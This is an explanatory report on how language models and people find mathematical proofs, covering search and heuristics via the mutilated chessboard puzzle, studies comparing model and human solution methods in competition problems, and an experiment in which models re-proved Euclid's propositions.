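# How language models find mathematical proofs, and what that means for checking them

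## What search, heuristics and proof mean

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from facts that mathematicians already accept. Computers have helped to produce proofs since the 1950s, at first with programs that specialists built for the purpose. Large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots, now write proofs too, including some that people had tried and failed to find. Many readers suspect that the models find proofs by trying a great many things where a mathematician would use judgement. A puzzle older than any of these programs illustrates most of the terms needed to test that suspicion.

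### One board, two proofs

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off has 62 squares left. In 1946, the philosopher Max Black posed the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover them exactly, and the answer is no.

A program can establish this by trying every possible covering. It goes through the board in reading order and always places the next domino on the first empty square. The squares above and to the left are already covered, so the domino can only point right or down. That gives at most two choices at each of 31 steps, or at most about 2.1 billion sequences of placements. The program backs up whenever it reaches a square where no domino fits. It never completes a covering, and the full record of its failed attempts proves that none exists.

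The other way is to look at the colours. Every domino covers one white square and one black square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners share a colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which dominoes cannot cover.

Either method works on an 8 × 8 board. On a 20 × 20 board, the upper limit on the number of sequences is 2¹⁹⁹, about 8 × 10⁵⁹, while the colouring argument needs only new totals. Real programs improve on blind enumeration, usually with a SAT solver, which decides whether a list of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes the standard translation, which has one yes-or-no variable for each place a domino could lie and a rule that exactly one domino covers each square. When an arrangement of 30 dominoes fails, a solver may work out that 14 of them were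 enough to cause the failure, and then skip every arrangement that contains those 14. Still, no solver in a 2018 competition settled the 20 × 20 board within 5,000 seconds. *Apply All, Prove Once*, by Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), reports that the solver Kissat produces a proof for that board with more than 65 million clauses (a clause is one constraint). Faster hardware would extend the method only to somewhat larger boards, because any proof that uses only resolution, the simple form of deduction underlying many such solvers, grows exponentially with the board.

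The translation into logic has no colours in it, so a program would have to invent them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, chose the puzzle as a challenge for this reason. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964), he observed that the problem is easy to state in logic but that the usual counting argument does not carry over easily, and he guessed that it would be very difficult for programs.

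People can also find proofs by forced calculation, with neither a bright idea nor trial and error, as the puzzle's later history shows. In a note added to the memo, *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964), McCarthy recalled that Shmuel Winograd offered a proof he called non-creative because it introduced nothing foreign to the problem, such as colours. A contest followed to find the least creative proof. Marvin Minsky's entry starts at the two-square diagonal beside a missing corner. Both squares need dominoes that reach into the next diagonal, which has three squares. That leaves one square there empty, so one domino crosses into the diagonal of four. By the same reasoning, three dominoes cross into the next diagonal, then two, then four, and finally three into the long diagonal of eight squares. Three more dominoes arrive from the other corner, which leaves two squares of the long diagonal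 with no possible partner.

Heule and his co-authors found an odder argument, which starts from the fact that two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, cover the same block as two vertical dominoes side by side. If a covering with the horizontal pair exists, then so does one with the vertical pair, so a program can ban the horizontal pair without changing whether a covering exists. If the program bans one more pattern on similar grounds, an ordinary solver finishes quickly. Heule and his colleagues noticed this while reading proofs generated by an experimental solver that was not even especially good at the puzzle. They concluded that computers should be left to find short arguments of their own without imitating human thought, though a person still had to read the output to recognize this one.

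How someone found a proof, what the finished proof contains and how long it takes to check are therefore separate matters. For a 50 × 50 board, Heule and colleagues produced a proof in about a second. A conversion then expanded it from roughly 92,000 steps to nearly 19 million, and their most trustworthy checker took 28 minutes to certify it. Bryant and colleagues got much shorter proofs by building in a disguised form of the colour count, using arithmetic modulo 3. For boards at least 380 squares wide, the proof is smaller than the list of constraints it refutes, but checking became impractical beyond a width of about 420, with one tool alone running for more than 30,000 seconds. Once a proof passes the check, how it was found doesn't affect its correctness. Bryant and colleagues point out that the result stands even if the solver that produced the proof has bugs.

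### Search as branching

In this report, search means finding a proof by generating many candidate steps or whole attempts and discarding the ones that fail. The standard way to picture this is as a tree. If every step offers *b* options and a solution takes *d* steps, the tree has *b*ᵈ paths from root to tip. With 30 options and 10 steps, that is 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ paths, and a computer that tried a million a second would need almost 19 years to try them all. If a guide keeps only the 3 most promising options at each step, the count falls to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the same computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

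The second program is still searching. If its guide kept only one option at each step, and that option was always right, the program would reach the answer without searching. Brute force, meaning search or calculation with little guidance about which options are promising, is the opposite extreme. Most real problem solving falls somewhere between the two. Pruning options risks discarding the right one. If only one path works and the guide keeps the right option 95% of the time, independently at each step, it preserves the whole path over ten steps only about 60% of the time.

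The figure of 30 comes from *An Example of Human Chess Play* (Newell and Simon, 1964), which took it as the typical number of moves available in a chess position. A game of 80 half-moves then has on the order of 10¹¹⁸ continuations, so every chess program of the day used rules to prune the tree of possible moves. Depending on the rules, the programs examined between 50 and 800,000 positions. One program that searched for forced checkmates found a combination eight moves deep after examining 52 branches, mainly because it first tried the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies.

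People search too. Newell and Simon drew on the work of the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players, from good club players to grandmasters, to think aloud about a position. In fifteen minutes a player considered perhaps a hundred positions, and certainly no more than two hundred. De Groot could not tell the stronger players from the weaker ones by how much they searched. He could tell them apart by showing them a position for a few seconds and asking them to reconstruct it, which grandmasters did perfectly. Their advantage seems to have been in what they saw on the board, which gave them a better guide to which branches of the tree to search.

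Sudden insight may also involve search. In the theory that Kaplan (1988) summarises in *AHA!*, a solver moves from one state of the problem to another by applying operators, and rules of thumb help to choose the operator. Kaplan and Herbert Simon later studied people working on the mutilated chessboard. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* reports that they treated insight problems as ordinary problems with a huge or badly defined space to search, and showed that making the crucial features more conspicuous raised the share of people who solved the puzzle. On this view, a person can search for the colouring idea among different ways of looking at the board. This is one theory of insight; a rival theory emphasises a change in how the solver represents the problem.

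A program can learn its guide instead of getting it from the programmer's own knowledge of the game. By 1959 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that improved its scoring of positions by playing and by analysing masters' recorded games. A guide, whether learned or built, can also be very narrow. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an automatic process that tailored solvers to single families of problems. One of its solvers for the mutilated chessboard solved all five test instances, while the baseline solved two. That solver returns "unknown" for any input outside its family.

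### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Newell and Simon called their pruning rules heuristics, and mathematicians use the word in a similar sense. George Pólya, whose 1945 book *How to Solve It* made the word popular, meant the purposeful moves of someone stuck on a problem, such as trying a special case, working backward from the conclusion, or looking for a related problem with a known solution. In this report, "heuristic" on its own means a move of Pólya's kind, such as trying a 4 × 4 board first.

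Researchers in interpretability, who study the computation inside neural networks, often use "heuristic" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a narrow pattern-matching rule that gives an answer without any general method. This report calls such a rule a *shallow heuristic*. For example, a network might answer "impossible" whenever a domino puzzle mentions missing corners. It would be right about the mutilated chessboard, but wrong about a board missing two corners at the ends of the same row. Dominoes can cover that board, because three fill what is left of the short row and four fill each of the other seven. Someone who counted colours would notice that this board, unlike the mutilated chessboard, has equal numbers of each.

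Saying that a model "uses heuristics" can be praise in Pólya's sense, meaning that the model approaches problems somewhat as a mathematician does. It can also be a criticism in the interpretability sense, where it means that the model has no real method and will fail when the problem's surface features change.

### How a language model writes a proof

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the function again on the longer text. A two-page proof takes a couple of thousand rounds. Developers first set the numbers by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing. The trained model is a learned guide in the sense above, because its probabilities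 usually favour a handful of the tens of thousands of tokens possible at each step.

This procedure never erases a token once it is written. A model can still change course by writing that an approach has failed and starting another. Many current models write at length like this before answering, and researchers call the text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It reads like a record of thinking, but how well it reflects the model's computation is a separate question.

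Much of these models' strength in mathematics comes from a later stage of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check accepts some of the attempts, for instance those whose final answer matches a known one. Training then adjusts the numbers so that the tokens in accepted attempts become more probable. This large-scale trial and error happens before anyone poses the new problem, much as Samuel's program practised before the match, so the model may then need few attempts. If the check covers only the final answer, the model earns the same reward for "no covering exists" whether it counted colours or applied the rule about missing corners.

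Search can also happen outside the model, when software runs it many times on the same problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. That is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, and how hard that is depends largely on the kind of proof.

### Proofs in prose and proofs for a computer

The colouring argument above is a natural-language proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose for a reader to judge. It omits whatever the author expects the reader to supply. A formal proof includes everything that matters to the logic. Its author writes it in a logical language using software called a proof assistant, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in work on language models, and Isabelle is an older one.

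The same argument exists as both a prose proof and a formal one. McCarthy wrote a prose version in 1995 that Windsteiger (2001), in *On a Solution of the Mutilated Checkerboard Problem*, describes as an elegant four-line proof. Paulson (1996), in *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, needed just over 200 lines of Isabelle, while an earlier formal version by another researcher ran to more than 500. Paulson's first version took him a little under 24 working hours. He spent a couple of those hours proving that a domino consists of one even square and one odd square, which a human reader would accept without question. Both proofs also rely on the fact that taking squares away from a set leaves fewer of them, which the prose proof never states. This is true only of finite sets (there are as many even numbers as whole numbers), so Paulson also had to prove that a collection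 of dominoes covers finitely many squares.

A formal proof can follow a human idea or come from brute force. Paulson's script follows the colouring idea throughout, with Isabelle's automatic tools filling in small steps, and it ran in 21 seconds on a workstation of the time. Kissat's 65-million-clause proof for the 20 × 20 board is also formal, and a computer can check it just as mechanically, but it doesn't use the colouring idea.

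## Comparisons of finished solutions by models and people

The colouring argument about the chessboard is easy to tell apart from a record of 65 million clauses, but the differences are harder to see when a person and a language model each write a page of ordinary mathematics. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure these differences by collecting solutions to the same problems and sorting the solutions by method. They mostly use competition problems, which have known answers and many published human solutions. The clearest differences are in geometry, and a single problem is enough to illustrate them.

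### One angle by two methods

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) discuss a geometry problem in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. In a triangle XYZ, the sides XY and YZ are equal and the angle at Y is 20°. A point P lies on XZ, twice as far from Z as from X. Q is the foot of the perpendicular from Z to the line YP. What is the angle XQY?

Two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, both solved this with coordinates, which describe each point in the figure by a pair of numbers. Qwen's solution puts the midpoint of XZ at the origin. The version here does the same, with somewhat shorter algebra. Let X = (−3, 0), Z = (3, 0) and P = (−1, 0). Then Y = (0, *h*), where *h* = 3 tan 80°, because the angle at X is 80°. Points on the line PY have the form P + *t*(1, *h*), with *t* = 0 at P and *t* = 1 at Y. The perpendicular from Z meets this line where 4 − *t*(1 + *h*²) = 0, so *t* = 4/(1 + *h*²) at Q.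 This is less than 1, so the direction from Q to Y is (1, *h*). The vector from Q to X is (−2 − *t*, −*th*). The dot product of these two vectors is −2 − *t*(1 + *h*²) = −6. Dividing by the product of their lengths gives cos XQY = −3/√(*h*² + 9) = −cos 80°, so the angle is 100°.

A synthetic argument works with the points, lines and circles themselves. Let M be the midpoint of XZ. Because XY = YZ, the line YM is perpendicular to XZ. Angles YMZ and YQZ are both right angles, so M and Q lie on the circle with diameter YZ. One line through P meets this circle at M and Z, and another meets it at Q and Y, so PQ × PY = PM × PZ by the power of a point theorem. If XZ has length 6, then PM = 1, PZ = 4 and PX = 2, so both products equal PX². Triangles PXQ and PYX also share the angle at P, so they are similar. Angle PQX therefore equals angle PXY, which is 80°, and angle XQY is 100° because P, Q and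 Y lie on a straight line.

Someone checking the coordinate solution has to confirm that the grid matches the problem and then follow the algebra. Software could check the algebra without a diagram. The likely mistakes are sign errors and similar slips. Qwen's own version, for instance, calculated the angle as 80° from the slopes of two lines, and then needed the directions of the lines to get 100°.

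The synthetic solution has fewer lines to check, but the reader must know the theorems and see that they apply. It also relies on the picture to show that Q lies between P and Y. Q does lie there, because PY is much longer than PX, which makes PQ shorter than PX. If Q were on the other side of P, the same reasoning would give 80°. But the reader also learns why the problem has a neat answer: 1:2 is exactly the ratio that makes PM × PZ equal to PX².

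The coordinate solution takes more calculation, but it isn't brute force, because nearly every step is forced once the coordinate system is chosen, as in Minsky's "non-creative" proof about the chessboard. Choosing the coordinate system still takes some judgement. GLM-5's solution put Y at the origin, which lost the benefit of the triangle's symmetry. The two annotators who compared the models' solutions for Petrov and colleagues both found GLM-5's more computationally demanding and Qwen's more elegant.

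### Which methods turn up

Models use coordinates more often than people do. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, built HM-ReasoningBench, a collection of 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution written by a person and one generated by a model. A language model read each solution and listed its main strategies, usually three to five. Matching rules then assigned the strategies to 30 templates, such as angle chasing, modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction.

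Human solutions used symmetry, invariants (quantities that stay the same while others change) and auxiliary constructions (added points, lines or circles, such as M and the circle above) more often, while model solutions used more algebraic manipulation, coordinates and equations. Liang and colleagues call the overall difference clear but moderate. It was largest in geometry and small in algebra and number theory, where people also work mainly with symbols.

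The labels in this study don't directly describe what each solution did, because the prompt asked for techniques that could be reused on similar problems. The paper also doesn't name the model that extracted the strategies or the one that wrote the solutions. If a single model wrote all the solutions, the results may partly reflect that model's habits.

Petrov and colleagues used several models and a finer sorting method. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 problems and covers 13 leading models, including some released as late as August 2026. They collected human solutions from official competition sources and from Art of Problem Solving, a website where enthusiasts discuss competition problems. A model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarised the technique in each solution and grouped solutions with similar techniques. On average, 24% of the correct model solutions were not grouped with any human solution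 (14% to 32% across models), and 31% of the human solutions were not grouped with any model solution.

The gap was again large in geometry. There, 47.3% of GPT-5.4's solutions had no human match, and models' unmatched solutions often used complex numbers, trigonometry or coordinates. Number theory also had many unmatched solutions (45.0% for Gemini 3 Flash), because models often used obscure techniques from the literature. Liang and colleagues found only a small gap in number theory, possibly because they sorted solutions into just 30 templates. An elementary argument about remainders and one that cites a little-known theorem about them could both count as "modular arithmetic", while a finer sorting would separate them.

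A solution without a human match need not be new to mathematics, because the set of human solutions is not exhaustive, as Petrov and colleagues note. People have little reason to post a routine calculation online once someone has shared an elegant argument, so such collections may under-represent the calculations that people do. The percentages also depend on how finely the model divides solutions into groups. When Petrov and colleagues repeated the grouping on smaller sets of solutions, the new groups agreed with the old ones on about 89% of pairs. This tests whether the grouping is consistent, but not whether a mathematician would group the solutions the same way.

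*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the strategies of four models with a set that people had coded from the website Art of Problem Solving. Each model produced fewer distinct valid strategies than the human set contained, and the shortfall was greatest in geometry and number theory. The models also produced valid strategies that the human set lacked, mostly in combinatorics and probability. Sampling more solutions uncovered more strategies, with diminishing returns, but did not close the gap. The human set pools the ideas of many people, so one person working alone might also fall short of it.

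### Calculation and brute force

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, looked for brute force directly. They took the puzzles that users had rated hardest on Braingle, a brainteaser website, and kept 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles after students from a university maths club removed ambiguous ones. Such puzzles need little specialist knowledge and often have both a quick solution and a laborious one. The researchers defined brute force as exhaustive search, with signs such as guess-and-check, reliance on code, or calculations that a person couldn't feasibly do. They used OpenAI's o3 model to classify each solution by this definition. The table gives the share labelled as brute force when the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning.

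| Solver | Mathematical puzzles | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Published human solutions | about 13% | about 10% |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 38.8% |

These models date from late 2024 to spring 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how much current models use brute force. Even then, most of each model's solutions avoided it. On the mathematical puzzles, o3 used brute force about as often as the human solver, though mostly on different puzzles. Both used it on 3.5% of the puzzles, only o3 did on 9.5%, and only the human solver did on 7.5%.

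A solution can avoid brute force without containing an insight, so Han and colleagues also asked o3 to divide solutions into steps and label each step as creative or rudimentary. A step was creative if it made the problem much easier through an innovative idea. Human solutions to the mathematical puzzles averaged 6.4 steps, of which 2.0 were creative. o3's own solutions averaged 8.2 steps, of which 1.9 were creative. By this count, o3's solutions contained about as much insight as the human ones and more routine work.

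The brute-force rates exclude empty responses, and o3 returned nothing for some of the hardest puzzles. Models tended to use brute force on slightly harder puzzles, so the omission probably lowers o3's rates a little. Most of the other models' percentages are multiples of 0.4, as they would be for 250 puzzles, so they seem to include the few puzzles that the students removed.

Telling o3 that it would get no credit for brute force also lowered its brute-force rate, from 13.0% to 6.3% on the mathematical puzzles and from 17.9% to 12.9% on the logical ones. The paper gives inconsistent figures for o3's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy fell, if at all.

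ProofRank evaluates proofs by newer models on five measures. Conciseness depends on how much text another model can delete without changing the argument. Computational ease is how well a proof avoids heavy algebra, enumeration and case checking, and cognitive simplicity is how easy the argument is to follow. Diversity is the range of methods a model uses by default, and adaptivity is its ability to use a method on request.

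To measure computational ease, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B read pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and pick the one that relied less on calculation. They converted the results into ratings like those used in chess, on a scale where a model rated 400 points higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons. The three most accurate models had the highest ratings: DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1636), GPT-5.6 Sol (1609) and GPT-5.4 (1566). GLM-5, which solved about half as many problems as GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated 829.

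The best models' proofs appear less computational than other models' proofs, which suggests that the best models don't succeed mainly by calculating harder. The pattern is less consistent below the top three. Qwen3.5-397B came fourth for computational ease but had the lowest accuracy of the 13 models, at 29.3%. Petrov and colleagues attribute its rating largely to a tendency to try elegant ideas where other models calculate. Across all the models, accuracy correlated only weakly with computational ease. The ratings also compare models only with one another, so they can't show whether the best models calculate more than people do.

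The results depended heavily on comparing only correct solutions. When Petrov and colleagues included wrong solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rating for computational ease dropped by 376 points. Many of the wrong solutions were simple because they skipped the difficult part of the problem.

### What models do on request

A model may be able to use methods other than its default. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) includes an extreme case, in which the researchers explicitly told the model to use the complex plane for a geometry problem. The human proof was more compact and easier to picture, but because of that instruction, the model's proof isn't further evidence that models prefer algebra.

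Petrov and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions on 11 models. Asking for less computation raised the median rating for computational ease by 250 points, enough to win about 65% of comparisons with a model at the old rating. The median drop in accuracy was 2.3 percentage points, though DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by 13.4. Strong pressure to be brief did more damage, lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 31.7 percentage points. The researchers found that models under this instruction skipped critical steps or asserted them without proof. When the models were all given the same instruction, their ranking stayed mostly the same, so each model kept some of its own style.

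The strongest models can also use more methods than appear in their default solutions. Across four separate attempts at a problem, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 1.42 distinct methods. When the prompt asked for several methods in one response, the average rose to 3.05. For all 11 models, the average rose from 1.78 to 2.39, but accuracy fell by a median of 11 points.

The researchers also asked models to solve problems with specific techniques from human solutions, excluding any that GPT-OSS-120B had used unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct proof with the requested technique in 90.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 77.7%, compared with 29.2% for Kimi K2.5. So if GPT-5.6 Sol solves a geometry problem with coordinates, that is weak evidence that it could not have found a synthetic proof, though it would be stronger evidence for a model like Kimi K2.5.

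Liang and colleagues studied a related problem in smaller models. A strategy that works for the person who wrote a solution may be useless to a model that receives it as a hint. They define strategy executability as the probability that a particular model solves a particular problem when a prompt of a fixed form includes the strategy. Strategy usage, by contrast, is how often the strategy appears in successful solutions. To estimate executability, they ran the model three times with the hint and counted correct answers, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that the estimate could never be 0 or 1. The estimate ranges from 1/5 for no correct answers to 4/5 for three.

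In tests on Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the strategies that appeared most often in solutions were not reliably the most useful as hints. Hints to set up coordinates or divide a problem into cases often worked better when they came from a model's solution, while hints about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when they came from a person's.

The triangle problem suggests why a human hint can fail. One typical hint in the study is to add points or lines that expose hidden angle relations, but a solver who follows it still has to think of the midpoint M, notice the circle and know that a product of lengths might help. The typical coordinate hint is to choose a coordinate system, write the conditions as equations and compute the answer. This leaves much less to invent, though the long calculation creates many chances for error. Liang and colleagues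 found a matching pattern in the errors of a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Human hints mainly reduced failures to find the right overall structure, while hints from models did more to reduce algebra mistakes.

The effects were modest. In five runs on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American competition, Qwen3-8B gave 101 correct answers out of 150 (67.3%) without hints, 106 (70.7%) with hints from human solutions and 104 (69.3%) with hints from model solutions. A system that chose among both kinds of hint by predicting which would be executable reached 111. The mismatch between usage and executability was smaller in stronger models, falling from 0.238 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.173 for GPT-5.1 on the researchers' scale.

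The score counts only correct answers, so a higher score after a hint doesn't prove that the model followed the hint. In a separate check on 100 problems, correct solutions were substantially more likely than incorrect ones to follow at least one of the suggested strategies, as judged by GPT-5.1. This is consistent with the hints helping, although differences in problem difficulty could produce the same association.

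### From the finished text back to the search

One of the brainteasers shows how little a finished solution can reveal about how it was found. Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. The first clues imply that Sandy has 5*k* dollars and Sue has 7*k*, for some whole number *k*. The last clue is that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. o3 worked out the ratio and then wrote that a direct check gives $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. Han and colleagues read this as a search through all possible amounts, which would mean checking up to 142,857 values of *k*.

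When the prompt discouraged brute force, o3 used algebra instead. Suppose Sue's amount has *n* digits, with first digit *d* and the remaining digits forming the number R. The clues then give R = *d*(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)/65. The expression in brackets is never a multiple of 5, so *d* must be 5 for the division to work. The expression must also be a multiple of 13, which for amounts of up to six digits happens only when *n* = 6. A reader can confirm in a few lines that there is exactly one answer, whereas a reader of the first solution must either repeat the search or trust it.

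The second text is easier to check, but the two texts may come from the same kind of search. A solver could find the answer by testing thousands of values and then work out the algebra that explains it. A solver could also derive the formula first, use it to get the answer, and write only that a direct check confirms the result.

Human solutions are just as selective. Han and colleagues suggest that some models' solutions are longer than human ones partly because they include failed attempts that a person would leave out. Petrov and colleagues scored only final answers, partly because the companies behind closed models don't release reasoning traces. Better evidence about the search has to come from other sources, such as controlled experiments like the one on Euclid's propositions, or the text that models write as they work.

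The labels depend on who assigns them, even as descriptions of the finished text. Han and colleagues had two models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, count the creative steps in the same 28 human solutions to very hard mathematical puzzles. Both models found an average of 7.8 steps per solution, but o3 counted an average of 2.1 as creative and DeepSeek-R1 counted 3.9. Solutions by o3 to these puzzles averaged 2.0 creative steps by o3's count and 3.3 by DeepSeek-R1's, so the choice of judge made a much bigger difference than the choice of solver. In one puzzle about arranging digits, DeepSeek-R1 labelled the final statement of the answer as a creative step.

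Coordinate and synthetic geometry are easier to tell apart. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) gives its human annotators this contrast as an example of two different approaches. It also tests an automatic filter in which one model proposes solution plans and another judges whether they are distinct. The filter's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 depending on which models filled the two roles. In ProofRank, the model judge agreed with human annotators on computational ease about 82% of the time, close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another. The finding that models calculate more in geometry is therefore better supported than any count of their insights.

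## An experiment in which models re-proved Euclid

Competition solutions are hard to compare because each solver can use any theorem they know. Proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek work from around 300 BC, are easier to compare. Its thirteen books start from a short list of assumptions and prove 465 propositions in order, each from the assumptions and earlier propositions, so anyone who re-proves them can work from the same results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models re-prove the propositions and compared the results each model used with those used in a standard English text.

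### Five runs through the *Elements*

Euclid starts from 132 definitions, five postulates about geometry (for example, that a straight line can join any two points) and five common notions about quantities in general (for example, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other). The human proofs in the study come from Thomas Heath's translation, which gives in brackets the earlier statements that a step relies on. The researchers took the list of these references for each human proof from Wolfram Research's *Structure of Euclid's Elements* (2020).

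Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to prove all 465 propositions three times. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each tried them once. For every proposition, the researchers' software started a new session in which the model could not see Heath's proof or any other attempt. The model received the statement to prove and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it could cite. It had to write a step-by-step proof and name every item the proof used.

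A separate AI judge looked for errors, and two of the researchers reviewed every error it reported in the Opus runs. They confirmed 26 errors among 1,395 proofs, and Opus later replaced all the faulty proofs with correct ones. The judge found no errors in the proofs by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Comparing the citation lists

The study's main measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For example, Proposition 1.5 (the fifth in Book 1) says that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Stephen Wolfram's essay *The Empirical Metamathematics of Euclid and Beyond* gives five references for the standard proof: Propositions 1.3 and 1.4, the first two postulates and the third common notion. If a model made the same argument but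 also listed the definition of an isosceles triangle and two more common notions, five items would appear in both lists and eight in at least one, so the similarity would be 5/8, or about 0.63.

Averaged over all the propositions, the similarity between citation lists was about 0.68 for two Opus runs and about 0.37 for an Opus run and Heath. The other two models' lists also generally resembled other models' lists more than Heath's.

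The models also cited different kinds of material. The table combines figures that Li and colleagues report with a few averages calculated from their totals.

| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per proof | 4.1 | 7.7 | about 10.5 | about 10.5 |
| Share that are definitions, postulates or common notions | 13% | about 40% | 40% | 48% |
| Citations of earlier propositions per proof | 3.5 | about 4.6 | about 6.3 | about 5.5 |
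| Average length in words | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |

The models also cited results from further back than Heath did. Li and colleagues measured the distance of a citation by counting propositions. For example, Proposition 4.4 cites Proposition 3.16, and Book 3 has 37 propositions, so the distance is 25. The mean distance was 111 for Opus and 86 for Heath. Some of that gap follows from the first finding, because postulates and common notions are counted as being at the very start of the *Elements*. But Opus's citations were still more distant than Heath's when the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions.

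### "Building from the ground up"

Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". They think a model tends to assemble an argument from basic materials where a person would cite an established result that already combines them. To support this, they examined the proofs in which Opus took a different route from Heath. For each one, they listed the items that only Opus cited, then traced Heath's citations back through the statements used to prove them, the statements used to prove those, and so on. On average, 47% of the items that only Opus cited were among these earlier statements. The figure was 53% for Fable 5.1 and 48% for GPT-6 Astra.

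So Heath's proof depends indirectly on about half of the extra material but not, at least according to his references, on the rest. The main text also gives no baseline for comparison. A proof late in the *Elements* rests on so many earlier statements that any random handful of citations would include some of them.

A related finding has a similar weakness. In 77% of the proofs that took a different route, at least one of the items that only Opus cited depended directly on another. For the items that only Heath cited, the figure was 30%. But the researchers looked up each side's dependencies in that side's own citation record, and Opus's record contains nearly twice as many links as Heath's. That alone would make links more common among the items that only Opus cited.

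The table also complicates the "ground up" description. All three models cited more earlier propositions per proof than Heath did. The share of basic materials still rose because the models added so many definitions, postulates and common notions. The description fits best where a model skipped Heath's theorems altogether, as in the example Li and colleagues chose to illustrate it.

### Proposition 5.18 by two routes

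In modern notation, Proposition 5.18 says that if *a* : *b* = *c* : *d*, then (*a* + *b*) : *b* = (*c* + *d*) : *d*. Anyone who treats ratios as fractions can prove this by adding 1 to both sides. Euclid couldn't do that, because he had no numbers for ratios such as a square's diagonal to its side. His Definition 5.5 compares multiples instead. It says that *a* : *b* = *c* : *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* is greater than, equal to or less than *nb* exactly when *mc* is respectively greater than, equal to or less than *nd*.

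Heath's text, which appears in Clay Mathematics Institute's *Book V, Proposition 18*, argues by contradiction. Suppose the conclusion is false, so that (*a* + *b*) : *b* equals (*c* + *d*) : *g* for some *g* different from *d*, and suppose first that *g* is smaller than *d*. Three earlier propositions then finish the job:

1. Proposition 5.17 allows the second term of each ratio to be subtracted from the first, so *a* : *b* = (*c* + *d* − *g*) : *g*.
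2. Since *a* : *b* also equals *c* : *d*, Proposition 5.11 gives (*c* + *d* − *g*) : *g* = *c* : *d*, because ratios equal to the same ratio are equal to each other.
3. The quantity *c* + *d* − *g* is larger than *c*. By Proposition 5.14, *g* must then be larger than *d*, which is a contradiction.

A similar argument rules out a *g* larger than *d*.

The AI proof goes back to Definition 5.5 and checks the conclusion directly. Clark University's *Proposition 18* includes a human-written proof of this kind, with two cases. Let *m* and *n* be any whole numbers. If *n* is no larger than *m*, then *m*(*a* + *b*) is greater than *nb*, because *mb* alone is at least as large as *nb*. Likewise, *m*(*c* + *d*) is greater than *nd*. If *n* is larger than *m*, subtracting *mb* from both *m*(*a* + *b*) and *nb* leaves *ma* and (*n* − *m*)*b*. By the definition, these compare the same way as *mc* and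 (*n* − *m*)*d*. Adding *md* to both gives *m*(*c* + *d*) and *nd*, so the comparison comes out the same way for both ratios, as Definition 5.5 requires.

The model's list for this proposition includes none of the propositions on Heath's list (5.11, 5.14 and 5.17), so the Jaccard similarity is zero. Heath's route is convenient for a reader who has just learned those three results. Unlike the direct proof, though, it has a gap, because it assumes that a suitable magnitude *g* exists. Heath remarks in *From Thales to Euclid*, his history of Greek mathematics, that this assumption isn't strictly legitimate until someone has proved it by a construction.

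Human mathematicians have also worked from the definition. Euclid proves Proposition 5.17 that way, with much the same subtraction. Robert Simson, an eighteenth-century editor of the *Elements*, replaced the proof of 5.18 with a direct one from Definition 5.5 and thought Euclid must originally have done the same. If Li and colleagues had used Simson's proof as their human baseline, the two lists would have shared at least that definition.

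### How different the arguments were

Proposition 5.18 is not typical of the 465. The AI judge also sorted the correct proofs by how they compared with Heath's. Some had exactly the same citations. Others reached the same key intermediate conclusions but with more or less detailed citations, which Li and colleagues call a difference in granularity. The rest reached the result by a different path.

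| Run | Same citations | Different granularity | Different path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, first run | 22 | 324 | 119 |
| Opus 4.6, second run | 18 | 325 | 122 |
| Opus 4.6, third run | 24 | 303 | 138 |
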